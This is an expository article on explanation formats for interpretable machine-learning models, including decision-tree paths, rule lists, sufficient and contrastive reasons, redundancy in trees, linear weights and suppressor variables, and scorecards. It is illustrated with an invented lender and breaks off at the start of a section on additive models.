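# Explanation formats for interpretable models and the properties of a good explanation

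## What an explanation of a model is, and which formats exist

In machine learning, an explanation is information given to a person about why a model produces its outputs. A model is a function fitted to data. It takes a list of features, such as a person's income and age, and returns a prediction, which may be a category ("decline") or a number (a price). Interpretable models are small and regular enough for people to read directly. Decision trees, points scores and sums of curves are the usual examples. For other models, such as large neural networks, people need a separate method to produce the explanation. An explanation's format is the form the information takes (a rule, a list of weights, a curve, an example, a text).

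Interpretable models long predate the rapid growth in papers and web searches on "explainable AI" that began around 2015. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) trace linear regression to Gauss, Legendre and Quetelet in the early nineteenth century and rule-based learning to the mid-twentieth century.

Lending is a standard case because the law already requires explanations there. Li (2026) points out in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* that under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a creditor who turns down a loan application must give the applicant specific reasons.

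### A constructed example

Take an invented lender who looks at three yes-or-no features of each applicant: a missed payment (M), high debt (D) and short employment (S). The lender declines anyone with a missed payment, and also anyone who has both high debt and short employment. As a decision tree, the policy looks like this:

```
Missed payment (M)?
├─ yes → decline
└─ no  → High debt (D)?
         ├─ no  → approve
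         └─ yes → Short employment (S)?
                  ├─ no  → approve
                  └─ yes → decline
```

Three yes-or-no features make eight possible applicants, and the lender declines five of them: the four with a missed payment, and the one with high debt and short employment but no missed payment. Call that last applicant Ana. Of the other four, Ben has all three features and Carla has only the missed payment. Ben and Carla reach the same leaf of the tree after one question, although Ben would have been declined for his high debt and short employment even without the missed payment.

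### The thing explained and the information given

The word "explanation" can mean the act of explaining or its result. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) uses separate terms for the two. The explanandum is the fact that needs explaining, the explanation is the process of describing it, and the explanans is the resulting description. A person then interprets the description by assigning meaning to it. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on measuring explanations, adopts these terms and illustrates them with an image classifier. The classification of one picture is the explanandum, the algorithm that computes a heatmap is the explanation, and the heatmap is the explanans. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses "explanation" for the information itself, which is closer to ordinary speech.

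The distinction still matters when an explanation looks wrong. If Ana receives an odd reason for her refusal, the fault may lie in the lender's model, in the method that computed the reason, or in how she reads it. Dembinsky and colleagues likewise point out that when a heatmap highlights an unexpected region, a viewer cannot tell from the picture whether the model or the explanation method has failed.

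*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) stresses that an explanation of a model describes how the model works, not how the world works. The tree shows why this lender declined Ana, but it is not evidence that she would have failed to repay. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a model of pneumonia deaths that assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" correctly explains that model, but a hospital that used the model for triage would have withheld the treatment that had lowered their risk.

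### Three ways to obtain an explanation

In the simplest case, the model is its own explanation. Subhash and colleagues write this as E(f) = f, where f is the model and E(f) is the information given to the user. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) holds that even an interpretable model needs a further component that extracts something to show, such as the weights of a linear regression or the path of one case through a tree. The disagreement is small in practice. A user probably wants the path for their own case rather than the whole tree, but someone can copy that path directly from the model without estimating anything.

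A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. Some methods use the model's internals, such as the gradients of a neural network. Others vary the inputs and record how the outputs change, without looking inside the model. For example, an analyst who could only query the lender's system might resubmit Ana's file without the high debt, see the answer change to "approve", and tell her what made the difference. The edited file is a counterfactual, which is a changed input that is as close as possible to the original but gets a different prediction.

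The remaining possibility is a surrogate model, an interpretable model that someone fits to imitate the predictions of another. Burkart and Huber's definitions show how little separates this from ordinary training. Let I be the set of interpretable models under consideration, say all trees of depth three, and L a measure of error. To train an interpretable model directly, one picks the w in I that minimises

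(1/n) Σ L(w(xᵢ), yᵢ),

the average error against the true outcomes yᵢ. To fit a surrogate for a black-box model b, one picks the w in I that minimises

(1/n) Σ L(w(xᵢ), b(xᵢ)),

with the black box's outputs in place of the true outcomes. A surrogate can therefore imitate a bad model very well, or predict the world accurately and still be a poor guide to the model it stands for. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, accordingly measure the two things separately, using the same formula with different targets: accuracy against the real outcomes, fidelity against the black box.

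Surrogates are also post-hoc, since they come after training, but they make their own predictions, which can be wrong. Suppose the lender kept the tree secret and an outsider fitted the rule "decline if there is a missed payment, otherwise approve". The rule agrees with the tree on seven of the eight possible applicants but disagrees on Ana.

These cases overlap. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online book on interpretable machine learning, gives the example of linear regression, a standard interpretable model. Multiplying each weight by the applicant's feature value and subtracting the average of that product over the data produces Shapley values, which most people regard as a post-hoc method for black boxes.

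### Local and global scope

A global explanation covers the whole model, and a local one covers a single prediction. For the lender, the tree is the global explanation and an applicant's path through it is a local one, so an interpretable model supplies both. Post-hoc methods usually have to target one or the other. For instance, a local surrogate is fitted by minimising the second formula above only over inputs near the case being explained.

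A surrogate can match a model much more closely near some applicants than near others. Here, the applicants "near" a given applicant are the applicant herself and the three who differ from her in one feature. The outsider's missed-payment rule matches the tree on all four applicants near Carla, but on only three of the four near Ana, and the one it misses is Ana herself.

*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) makes a similar distinction based on purpose. It calls explanations of a specific decision or group of decisions "justification" and all others "teaching", which it finds the literature largely ignores. A loan applicant needs justification first, while someone auditing the lender needs to know what the model does with people who have not applied yet.

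### Three senses of transparency

Calling a model interpretable leaves open what a person is supposed to be able to do with it. Lipton distinguishes three senses of transparency.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation to the prediction. The lender's tree easily meets this standard. Lipton notes that for trees, simulatability can refer to the size of the whole tree or to the work needed for one prediction, because the total number of nodes may grow much faster than the length of any one path. A tree with thousands of leaves may be too large to survey but still quick to follow for one applicant. What counts as reasonable time is subjective, but human capacity is limited enough that Lipton considers no model class inherently simulatable. A deep tree, an unwieldy rule list or a linear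 model with very many features can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. For example, a node in a decision tree might represent "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". This requirement rules out models built on heavily engineered or anonymous features. Lipton also warns that a weight can depend on which other features the model includes. The weight that links vaccination to flu risk, for instance, may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

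Lipton uses "algorithmic transparency" to refer to transparency of the training procedure. For linear models, people understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but they have no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

Later authors have changed the meaning of algorithmic transparency, sometimes without saying so. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) describes it as understanding the procedure by which the model generates its output, and gives the example of nearest neighbours, which finds the most similar known case and copies its label. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of sixteen interpretable methods by Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, follows the newer meaning. It classes trees and symbolic regression (a search for a short formula that fits the data) as simulatable, linear and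 additive models as decomposable, and nearest neighbours and naive Bayes as algorithmically transparent. It limits ordinary trees to a depth of six to keep them simulatable.

The shift affects how the senses relate. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats them as nested levels, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That is plausible if algorithmic transparency refers to prediction. It fails in Lipton's original sense, since anyone can run the lender's three questions in their head even if nobody could analyse the procedure that produced them. The gap between simulatability and decomposability is less controversial. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) equates them with understanding a model as a whole and understanding it module by module, and Molnar and colleagues observe that a person can interpret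 a model's components without grasping the whole. *Methods Overview* would reserve "entirely interpretable" for very short trees and very sparse linear models, "if at all".

### What a person can read off each model class

The table draws mainly on the descriptions in Guidotti and colleagues, Burkart and Huber, and Billa and colleagues.

| Model class | Global reading | Local reading |
|---|---|---|
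| Decision tree | All questions and outcomes, with the features near the top standing out | The path from the first question to the outcome |
| Rule list (ordered) | The rules in sequence | The first rule that matches, given that the earlier ones did not |
| Rule set (unordered) | Each rule on its own | Every rule that matches, plus the method for settling conflicts |
| Linear or logistic regression | One weight per feature | Each weight multiplied by the person's feature value |
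| Points score | The table of points and the threshold | The person's points and total, set against the threshold |
| Additive model | One shape function (a curve) per feature, sometimes with pairwise interactions | The height of each curve at the person's value |
| Symbolic regression | A formula | The formula with the person's values filled in |
| Naive Bayes | How likely each feature value is within each class | How far each of the person's values shifts the probabilities |
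| k-nearest neighbours | The stored cases and the similarity measure | The k most similar cases and their outcomes |

The global column applies only to small models. If a model has hundreds of weights or is a very deep tree, a person may be able to use only the local column. Nearest-neighbour models are inherently easier to explain locally than globally. Billa and colleagues argue that one could in principle understand the whole model by examining the stored cases, but any sizeable dataset has a lot of them.

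### Two classifications of formats

*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) sorts explanations into model-based, attribution-based and example-based ones. Subhash and colleagues use nearly the same three groups but define them more precisely. A function-based explanation, such as a tree, rule set or surrogate, lets a person work out an output from an input, so its prediction can differ from the model's. A feature attribution is a list of numbers that measure how much each feature contributed to one prediction. An example-based explanation is a set of representative cases from the dataset.

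Dembinsky and colleagues divide explanations into five types: feature attributions, concept explanations, example explanations, white-box surrogates and natural-language explanations. Concepts are properties that people recognise, such as a visual pattern, and researchers typically extract them from a network's intermediate calculations. Natural-language explanations include only text with content of its own, which excludes a list of attributions that a template has put into sentences. In that case, Dembinsky and colleagues would evaluate the underlying list instead.

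The two schemes overlap a good deal but disagree at the edges:

- A directly interpretable model is a function-based explanation for Subhash and colleagues. Dembinsky and colleagues leave such models out of scope, though they expect many of their measures to carry over.
- Subhash and colleagues count concept bottleneck models, which first translate features into concepts and then predict from the concepts, among the functions. They have no group for free text.
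- Counterfactuals are examples for Dembinsky and colleagues. They fit the other scheme awkwardly, since a counterfactual need not be a real case from the dataset.
- LIME, a widely used method that fits a small linear model around one input and reports its weights, is both a surrogate and an attribution. Dembinsky and colleagues accept this and say that their types are not mutually exclusive.

The distinction Subhash and colleagues draw between functions and attributions is more useful for choosing a format. Suppose Ana receives a list that gives high debt and short employment equal weight and a missed payment none. She learns what counted against her, but not whether clearing the debt would be enough or whether she must also wait until she has been employed longer. The tree shows that either change alone would get her approved. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* uses "attribute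 identity" for which features mattered and "attribute use" for how the model used them. Li makes the same criticism of attributions in general, that single numbers cannot express a relationship that holds only under certain conditions, and proposes natural language as the remedy. Rules and trees can also express such conditions, and they do so less ambiguously.

The format also limits how an explanation can be checked. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the published measures of explanation quality into 41 groups. They found 25 that apply to feature attributions, and only two that anyone had reported using on natural-language explanations.

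### Four properties

The literature has many competing lists of what makes an explanation good, and four properties are central.

- Fidelity is how truly an explanation represents what the model does.
- Completeness is how much of what determines the prediction the explanation covers.
- Parsimony is how little a person has to read and hold in mind to use the explanation.
- Stability is whether similar inputs, repeated runs and equally good models receive similar explanations.

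Authors use different names for these properties, and sometimes use the same name for different things. Li, for example, defines fidelity as agreement with the true relationships in the data rather than with the model's behaviour. Under that definition, the statement that asthma lowers the predicted risk of death could count as unfaithful, even though it correctly describes the pneumonia model.

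## Explanations as paths and rules: decision trees, rule lists and rule sets

As Guidotti and colleagues describe, an applicant's path through a decision tree is also an if-then rule whose conditions are the answers along the way and whose outcome is the leaf. Ana's path becomes "if there is no missed payment, and debt is high, and employment is short, then decline". The lender's tree has four leaves, so it gives four rules. Every applicant satisfies exactly one of them, so it is always clear which rule to report.

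The lender could write the same policy as an ordered rule list:

```
if missed payment                       → decline
else if high debt and short employment  → decline
else                                    → approve
```

A rule "fires" when the case meets all its conditions, and in an ordered list the first rule to fire decides the outcome. For Ana that is the second rule, which mentions only debt and employment. But only applicants without a missed payment reach it, so the full explanation includes the failure of the first rule. Likewise, the tenth rule in a list may look short, but the full explanation also includes the nine rules that failed before it. The final "else" has no conditions, so an approved applicant learns only which grounds for refusal did not apply. Falling rule lists sort the rules by the probability of a given outcome, so the order is also informative.

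In an unordered rule set, each rule applies independently of the others. The lender's set would contain "decline if there is a missed payment" and "decline if debt is high and employment is short". Both rules apply to Ben, and either one fully explains his refusal. Overlapping rules conflict when they have different outcomes. If the lender added "approve if debt is low", Carla would satisfy both that rule and the missed-payment rule. The lender would need a way to settle the conflict, such as a vote or a ranking of the rules, and Carla would need to know that method to understand her result.

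Rules can also be more compact than paths. An m-of-n rule applies when at least m of n listed conditions hold. "Decline if at least two of the three warning signs are present" is one line, but a tree needs six leaves to express it.

### How depth limits an explanation

The depth of a tree is the number of questions on its longest path. If every question has two answers, a tree of depth d gives local explanations of at most d conditions, but the whole tree can have up to 2ᵈ − 1 questions and 2ᵈ leaves. At depth six, an applicant reads at most six conditions, while an auditor reading the whole tree may have to check 63 questions and 64 leaves. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) trained a tree with a depth limit of six on a letter-recognition dataset, and it reached the maximum of 64 leaves.

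Several questions on a path may concern the same feature. If a path establishes that someone is over 25, under 60 and over 40, a reader can merge these conditions into one range, 40 to 60. Merging is harder across a whole tree, where tests of one feature are scattered over different branches. In *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, Upadhya and Cohen (2025) try to avoid this repetition by letting each node apply a curve to one feature, so that a single node can send several separate ranges of values down the same branch. On a toy dataset, an ordinary tree needed six splits and a depth of four, while theirs needed two nodes. The path gets shorter, but each condition on it takes longer to read. Their follow-up, *Literati* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2026), therefore caps both the depth of the tree and the number of points at which a node's curve may switch between left and right,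 where a curve with one switch is an ordinary threshold.

### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

A short path can still contain conditions that did no work. Ana's path includes "no missed payment", although a missed payment would not have saved her. Researchers in logic-based explainability have a precise way to say which conditions matter, which Marques-Silva (2024) surveys in *Logic-Based Explainability*. Let f be the model, v the applicant's feature values and c the predicted class. A set of features A is enough for the prediction if

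for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in A, then f(x) = c.

A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, is a set that meets this condition and stops meeting it if any feature is removed. Ana's only sufficient reason is the combination of high debt and short employment. The model declines anyone who shares those two values, whatever their payment history.

Its counterpart, the contrastive explanation, answers the question "why not the other outcome?" It is a set of features B such that

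for some input x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside B, and f(x) ≠ c,

again with no feature to spare. Ana has two contrastive explanations, {debt} and {employment}, because changing either one would get her approved. A contrastive explanation names the features to change, whereas a counterfactual supplies the changed values as well.

Ben has two sufficient reasons, {missed payment} and {debt, employment}. To be approved, he would have to clear the missed payment and also fix either his debt or his employment, so his contrastive explanations are {missed payment, debt} and {missed payment, employment}. Each of his sufficient reasons shares at least one feature with each of his contrastive explanations, and this is true for any prediction. If the two had no feature in common, one could hold the sufficient reason fixed, change the features in the contrastive explanation and flip the prediction, which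 contradicts the definition of a sufficient reason. Izza and colleagues use this relationship in both directions, since the minimal sets that overlap every contrastive explanation are exactly the sufficient reasons.

A sufficient reason can have no feature to spare and still not be the shortest one. Ben's {debt, employment} qualifies even though {missed payment} is shorter. Finding one sufficient reason for a tree is easy, but finding a shortest one is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in all cases.

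Marques-Silva extends the definition to numerical predictions by replacing "the same class" with "within δ of the original output", where the user chooses δ. A sufficient reason for a house valuation would then be a set of features that keeps the predicted price within, say, £10,000 of the original.

"Every possible input" includes combinations that never occur, so a sufficient reason may keep a condition only to rule out an applicant who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years of employment. Izza and colleagues show how to exclude such inputs by adding constraints, which someone has to write first.

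### Removing redundant conditions from a path

Izza and colleagues give a simple procedure for reducing a path to a sufficient reason:

1. Free every feature that the path does not test, so that it may take any value.
2. Pick a feature on the path and free it too.
3. Walk down the tree from the top. At a question about a freed feature, follow every branch. At any other question, follow only the branches that agree with the path.
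4. If every leaf reached predicts the same class as the original, leave the feature free. Otherwise, put its condition back.
5. Repeat from step 2 until each feature on the path has had its turn.

For Ana, the missed-payment condition is unnecessary because both of its branches end in "decline". The "yes" branch leads there directly, and the "no" branch leads there through high debt and short employment. The debt condition has to stay, because an applicant with no missed payment and low debt reaches "approve". The employment condition also has to stay, because freeing it opens a route to "approve". This reduces the explanation from three conditions to two, high debt and short employment.

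The running time grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree times the number of features. Izza and colleagues give two other polynomial-time methods. One compares the path with each leaf that predicts a different class and, for each, keeps at least one feature on which the two differ. Ana's path differs from one "approve" leaf only on debt and from the other only on employment, so this method keeps both features, which is the same answer as before. The other method encodes the problem in a restricted form of logic that solvers handle quickly.

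The explanation can keep the ranges from the path instead of the person's exact values. One published tree that Izza and colleagues examine predicts reoffending from prior offences, age and juvenile crimes. It predicts that a 25-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes will reoffend, and the juvenile record is redundant. "Two priors and aged 25" is a correct reason, but "two or three priors and aged 25 or under" is also correct and much more informative.

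The procedure only removes conditions, so it cannot find a reason that involves features that are not on the path. For Ben, it returns "missed payment" and omits his second sufficient reason.

### How much redundancy trees contain

Izza and colleagues prove that a path can test every feature even when one feature is enough to explain the decision. Suppose a lender declines anyone who has at least one of m warning signs. Whichever sign the tree tests first, a "yes" leads to refusal, and a "no" leaves the same problem with m − 1 signs. The tree must contain a path that runs "no, no, no, …, yes" through all m features. The final "yes" alone is sufficient for refusal, so the path is m times as long as it needs to be. Even the smallest tree has such a path, and reordering the questions only changes which applicants follow it.

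They also show that a tree is free of redundancy only if every path is itself a sufficient reason, and most functions have no such tree. For example, the invented lender refuses applicants who have missed a payment and applicants who have both high debt and short employment. These two grounds overlap, since Ben meets both. But a tree sends each applicant down a single path, so it has to add a condition to one of the grounds so that they no longer overlap. Every tree for this policy therefore has at least one redundant path.

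Izza and colleagues measured how common this is by checking published trees and training new ones on 67 public datasets. They trained the new trees with Interpretable AI (IAI), a program designed to produce readable trees, which they limited to a depth of six, and with Incremental Tree Induction (ITI), an older method. On average, 32.1% of paths in the IAI trees and 46.9% in the ITI trees had at least one redundant condition. The table shows some of their results alongside the invented lender's tree.

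| Tree | Depth | Leaves | Redundant paths | Possible inputs on those paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented lender's tree | 3 | 4 | 50% | 25% |
| First figure in the book that introduced CART, a standard tree learner | 3 | 4 | 50% | 25% |
| IAI, lending data | 6 | 23 | 73% | 80% |
| IAI, car data | 6 | 22 | 86% | 89% |
| IAI, pendigits data | 6 | 61 | 0% | 0% |
| OSDT (an optimal sparse tree learner), tic-tac-toe | 5 | 8 | 75% | 37% |
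| GOSDT (its successor), monk2 puzzle data | 6 | 9 | 55% | 48% |

All 24 of the textbook and survey examples listed have redundant paths, from 11% of the paths in one tree to 80% in another. Optimal sparse trees do no better. Their learners typically balance errors against the number of leaves, and a tree with few leaves can still have redundant paths. In the tic-tac-toe tree, one path tests five squares, but an x in both the top-right and bottom-right squares determines the prediction, whatever the other three contain.

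The last column counts every possible combination of feature values equally, so 80% of possible inputs may not correspond to 80% of real borrowers. On the redundant paths of the IAI trees, the average share of unnecessary features ranged from 17% to 45% across the datasets shown. Since a path has at most six conditions, usually only one or two are unnecessary, which makes the explanation longer than it needs to be but still readable.

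Deep trees can have paths that few people would read in full, even when far fewer features are sufficient for the prediction. An ITI tree for thyroid data had a path of 40 conditions where five or six features were sufficient. On a traffic-accident dataset, a tree with 9,969 nodes had a path of 48 conditions that reduced to nine features. Part of the gap probably arises because ITI trees often test the same feature repeatedly, while a sufficient reason includes each feature only once.

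The remedy is cheap. Removing the redundancy took an average of 0.06 seconds per IAI tree, against 70 seconds to train one.

### Whether redundancy makes trees uninterpretable

Decision trees have long been considered highly interpretable. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) quotes the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote in 2001 that "on interpretability, trees rate an A+". Izza and colleagues, however, conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means that explanations are succinct.

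A defender of trees can reject that condition. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, treat the rule of the path as the explanation of a tree's prediction, as most rule-based methods do, and regard sufficient reasons as a separate notion. A path shows how the model computed its output, whereas a sufficient reason shows what guarantees that output. The lender's software checked Ana's payment history before her debt, and an auditor who wants to confirm that the software works as described needs to see that step. Redundant conditions also don't stop anyone from working through the tree by hand, so the lender's tree remains simulatable in Lipton's sense.

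This reply is sound, but it makes the path less valuable than it first appears. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) observe in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* that a tree represents both a classifier and an order for evaluating it, and that this order is often arbitrary. An equivalent tree that tested debt first could decline Ana without testing her payments. A path is therefore faithful to the computation, but part of it may be there only because of how the tree happened to be trained.

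McTavish and colleagues remove the order altogether. They convert the tree into the shortest equivalent set of alternatives, each a list of conditions that must all hold. For the lender, this gives:

- decline if there is a missed payment, or if debt is high and employment is short;
- approve if there is no missed payment and debt is low, or if there is no missed payment and employment is long.

In effect, the tree has become a rule set with no redundant conditions. The new form also handles missing data better. If the lender has lost Ana's payment record, it can't get past the tree's first question, but the second ground for refusal still decides her case. The conversion can be slow for large trees, since the problem is NP-complete, and the shortest form may leave out some sufficient reasons. McTavish and colleagues offer a longer form that includes them all.

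For an applicant, the sufficient reason is the better explanation. If Ana's refusal letter listed "no missed payment" among the grounds, she might well think that paying on time had counted against her. The auditor should have the path. The same explanation need not serve both readers, and *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) presents a single system that produces path, sufficient and contrastive explanations from the same tree.

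The case against trees is therefore weaker than it first appears. Izza and colleagues show that a raw path is often a poor answer to "why was I declined?", but also that a better answer takes a fraction of a second to compute, while the same computation is hard for many other kinds of model. They suggest that this ease of explanation justifies calling trees interpretable.

### When many rules apply at once

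Some rule-based models combine the outputs of several rules to make a prediction, rather than using just one. RuleFit extracts rules from a large collection of trees and weights each rule by regression. FIGS grows a small number of trees and sums the values of the leaves that a case reaches. SIRUS selects rules that appear often in a random forest (a collection of randomised trees) and averages their outputs. Each rule in these models is easy to read, but explaining a prediction requires reading all the rules that contributed to it.

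Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, fitted RuleFit, FIGS and SIRUS to five datasets and examined how their rules combined. With RuleFit, the average number of rules that fired for a new case ranged from 6.7 to 19.2 across the datasets, and the maximum for a single case was 35. FIGS activates exactly one leaf per tree, so each prediction had between one and 18 contributions. All ten SIRUS rules contribute to every prediction, because each rule adds one value when its condition holds and another when it fails.

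The rules also overlapped, sometimes with weights of opposite signs. In a RuleFit model of crab data, two rules placed upper limits on the same three features, with slightly different cut-offs. One had a weight of −1.23 and the other +0.17. Each covered 38 training cases, 36 of which were the same. For these 36 crabs, the two rules together contributed −1.06, so someone who read only the second rule would get the direction of the combined effect wrong.

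Nested rules cause a similar difficulty. In a FIGS model for hepatitis, one tree added 0.192 to the score of patients with albumin up to 28.5 and bilirubin up to 13.5. Another tree subtracted 0.022 for patients with albumin up to 28.5 and bilirubin up to 16.5. Every patient in the first group is also in the second, so the effect of low bilirubin changes in steps across two trees, and a doctor has no single boundary to check.

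These sums are exact, and Krishnamoorthy accepts that they are mathematically sound. The evidence is limited to one split of each dataset and chosen examples of overlap, and nobody measured how long people took to understand the models. Krishnamoorthy was also arguing for a rival method, which allows each original feature to appear in at most one tree. Applying that limit strictly, to single-feature terms as well as trees, lowered AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases, by an average of 1.8 percentage points. Even so, the counts show that a prediction can be hard to read when the individual rules are readable.

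Adding rules up also changes what each one means. When "high debt and short employment" fires in the lender's rule set, it is enough to decline Ana. In a weighted sum, the same rule would only move her score towards refusal, and other rules could outweigh it. To see how much it mattered, she would have to compare its weight with everything else in the total.

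## Explanations as weights, points, curves and equations: linear, scoring and additive models

Linear, scoring and additive models predict by adding up a separate amount for each feature. As the feature's value changes, the amount follows a straight line in a linear model and a curve in an additive model. In a scoring system, it is a fixed number of points. Listing the amounts for one case gives the whole calculation. Learned equations can also multiply or divide features.

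### What a coefficient means

A linear model has the form

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d,

where b is a constant. The coefficient, or weight, wⱼ is the change in the prediction when feature j rises by one unit and every other feature stays the same. Take an invented model that prices a house at £50,000, plus £2,000 per square metre of floor area, minus £1,000 per year of age. If someone records the area in square feet instead, its weight falls to about £186, although every prediction stays the same. The size of a weight is therefore no guide to a feature's importance unless the reader also knows the units.

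Analysts often deal with this by dividing each feature by its standard deviation, so that each weight refers to a change of one standard deviation. This makes the weights comparable but dependent on the dataset. In a town where the houses are all about the same size, the same pricing model would have a much smaller standardised weight for area.

Logistic regression predicts a probability p, and its weighted sum gives the logarithm of the odds:

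ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d.

A one-unit rise in feature j adds wⱼ to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^wⱼ. If a missed payment has a weight of 0.7, it roughly doubles the odds of default. The effect on the probability depends on the rest of the application. A missed payment raises one applicant's probability of default from 5% to just under 10%, and another's from 50% to 67%.

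### From a coefficient to a contribution

The simplest way to explain one prediction is to multiply each feature's value by its weight. A house of 100 square metres gets £200,000 for its area, whichever unit the model uses. But these products still depend on where each feature's scale starts. A house built in 1990 is 36 years old in 2026, so at −£1,000 per year its age contributes −£36,000. If the model used the year of construction instead, the weight would be +£1,000 and the contribution +£1,990,000, with a large negative constant to compensate.

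Subtracting the average, which gives the Shapley values mentioned earlier, solves this problem:

contribution of feature j = wⱼ × (xⱼ − average of xⱼ).

If the average house dates from 1976, the 1990 house gets +£14,000 for being newer, under either way of recording age. The constant becomes the prediction for an average house, and each contribution shows how far one feature moves this house's prediction away from it. The result still depends on which houses went into the average. A refused applicant's contributions, for example, might be quite different if the average covers all applicants rather than only approved ones.

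To shorten long lists of weights, Molnar and colleagues point to LASSO, a fitting method that shrinks many weights to exactly zero.

### When a correct weight misleads about the world

Suppose a lender wants to estimate an applicant's savings, z. The applicant's bank balance also includes n, the unspent part of their last pay, and the lender can see n separately. The two features are then

x₁ = z + n and x₂ = n.

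Assume that unspent pay is unrelated to savings. The best model of savings, z, is x₁ − x₂, the bank balance minus unspent pay. It recovers z exactly, with weights of 1 and −1. For an applicant with £3,000 in the bank, £2,000 of it unspent pay, the model correctly predicts savings of £1,000. Unspent pay has a negative weight even though it is unrelated to savings, so someone reading the weights might wrongly conclude that people with more unspent pay save less.

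*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) applies the same arithmetic to brain recordings. In its first example, one sensor picks up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. In its second, the irrelevant sensor gets twice the weight of the relevant one. The relevant sensor alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition being predicted and the irrelevant one 0.04, but the best weighted combination reaches 0.92. A surgeon who relied on large weights to locate a brain function could therefore cut in the wrong place.

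A feature that improves predictions in this way, without being related to the target, is called a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure changes with age, a model may need age to judge whether a reading is unusual.

The weight of −1 is still correct under the definition of a coefficient. If two applicants have the same balance, the one with more unspent pay must have less in savings. It is a mistake to drop the condition "with the same balance", because in practice £500 more in unspent pay would raise both features by £500 and leave the prediction unchanged.

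The 2013 paper proposes activation patterns as a remedy for linear models. For a model with one output, the pattern is proportional to each feature's covariance with that output. In the savings example, the balance has a positive covariance with the output and unspent pay has zero covariance, so the pattern is proportional to (1, 0). This correctly identifies the feature that carries information about savings, but it can't be used to calculate the prediction. An applicant therefore needs the weights to check the lender's arithmetic, while a researcher studying who saves needs the pattern. The weights and the pattern are guaranteed to identify the same features only when the features are uncorrelated.

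Post-hoc methods can have the same problem. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) notes that the gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so a gradient-based explanation also assigns importance to the suppressor. This can have serious consequences in an audit for discrimination. If a hiring model has a non-zero weight on sex, it may be using sex to predict job performance or removing an effect of sex from another feature. Haufe and colleagues argue that telling which requires knowing how the features and the target are related.

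### Points

A scoring system, or scorecard, gives whole-number points for each condition that a case meets and compares the total with a threshold. The lender's tree can be rewritten this way:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed payment (M) | 2 |
| High debt (D) | 1 |
| Short employment (S) | 1 |
| **Decline at** | **2 or more** |

This is the same function as the tree. A missed payment reaches the threshold alone, while high debt and short employment reach it only together. Ana and Carla each have two points, and Ben has four.

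The points make trade-offs easier to see. One missed payment counts as much as high debt and short employment combined. The totals show how far each applicant is from approval. Ana needs to lose one point and Ben needs to lose three. The questions on the scorecard also have no order, so Ana's explanation does not start with a payment check that made no difference.

The tree makes it easier to see when a case is settled. Carla's case takes one question, while a clerk filling in the scorecard would normally check all three conditions. The tree also shows which combinations lead to refusal, which a reader of the scorecard has to work out by adding. And trees can express policies that no scorecard with one fixed number of points per condition can. Suppose a lender declined people with exactly one of two warning signs. On a scorecard, each sign would need enough points to reach the threshold alone,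 so anyone with both would be declined too.

The gap between two applicants' totals is informative about their relative risk only if the lender fitted or checked the points against actual repayment. If the lender instead awarded 3, 2 and 2 points and declined at 3 or more, all eight possible applicants would get the same decisions as before. But Ana would have four points and Carla three, although they tied under the first scorecard. The decisions alone don't show which of them is riskier.

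Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, distinguish scorecards from tallies, which give every condition one point. The earlier m-of-n rule is a tally. They note that traditional credit scorecards often sort measurements into bins, such as ranges of income, and that the newer methods SLIM, RiskSLIM and FasterRisk learn scorecards with few conditions and whole-number points directly from data.

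*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) describes a way to turn points back into a tree by asking about one feature at a time and stopping when the remaining features cannot change the outcome. Asking about the missed payment first gives the lender's original tree. With p features, no path needs more than p questions, because each question can have one branch for each of its feature's bins.

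### Curves

Bins replace a straight line with steps, and a generalised additive model (GAM) allows any shape. Its formula is

g(prediction) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ).

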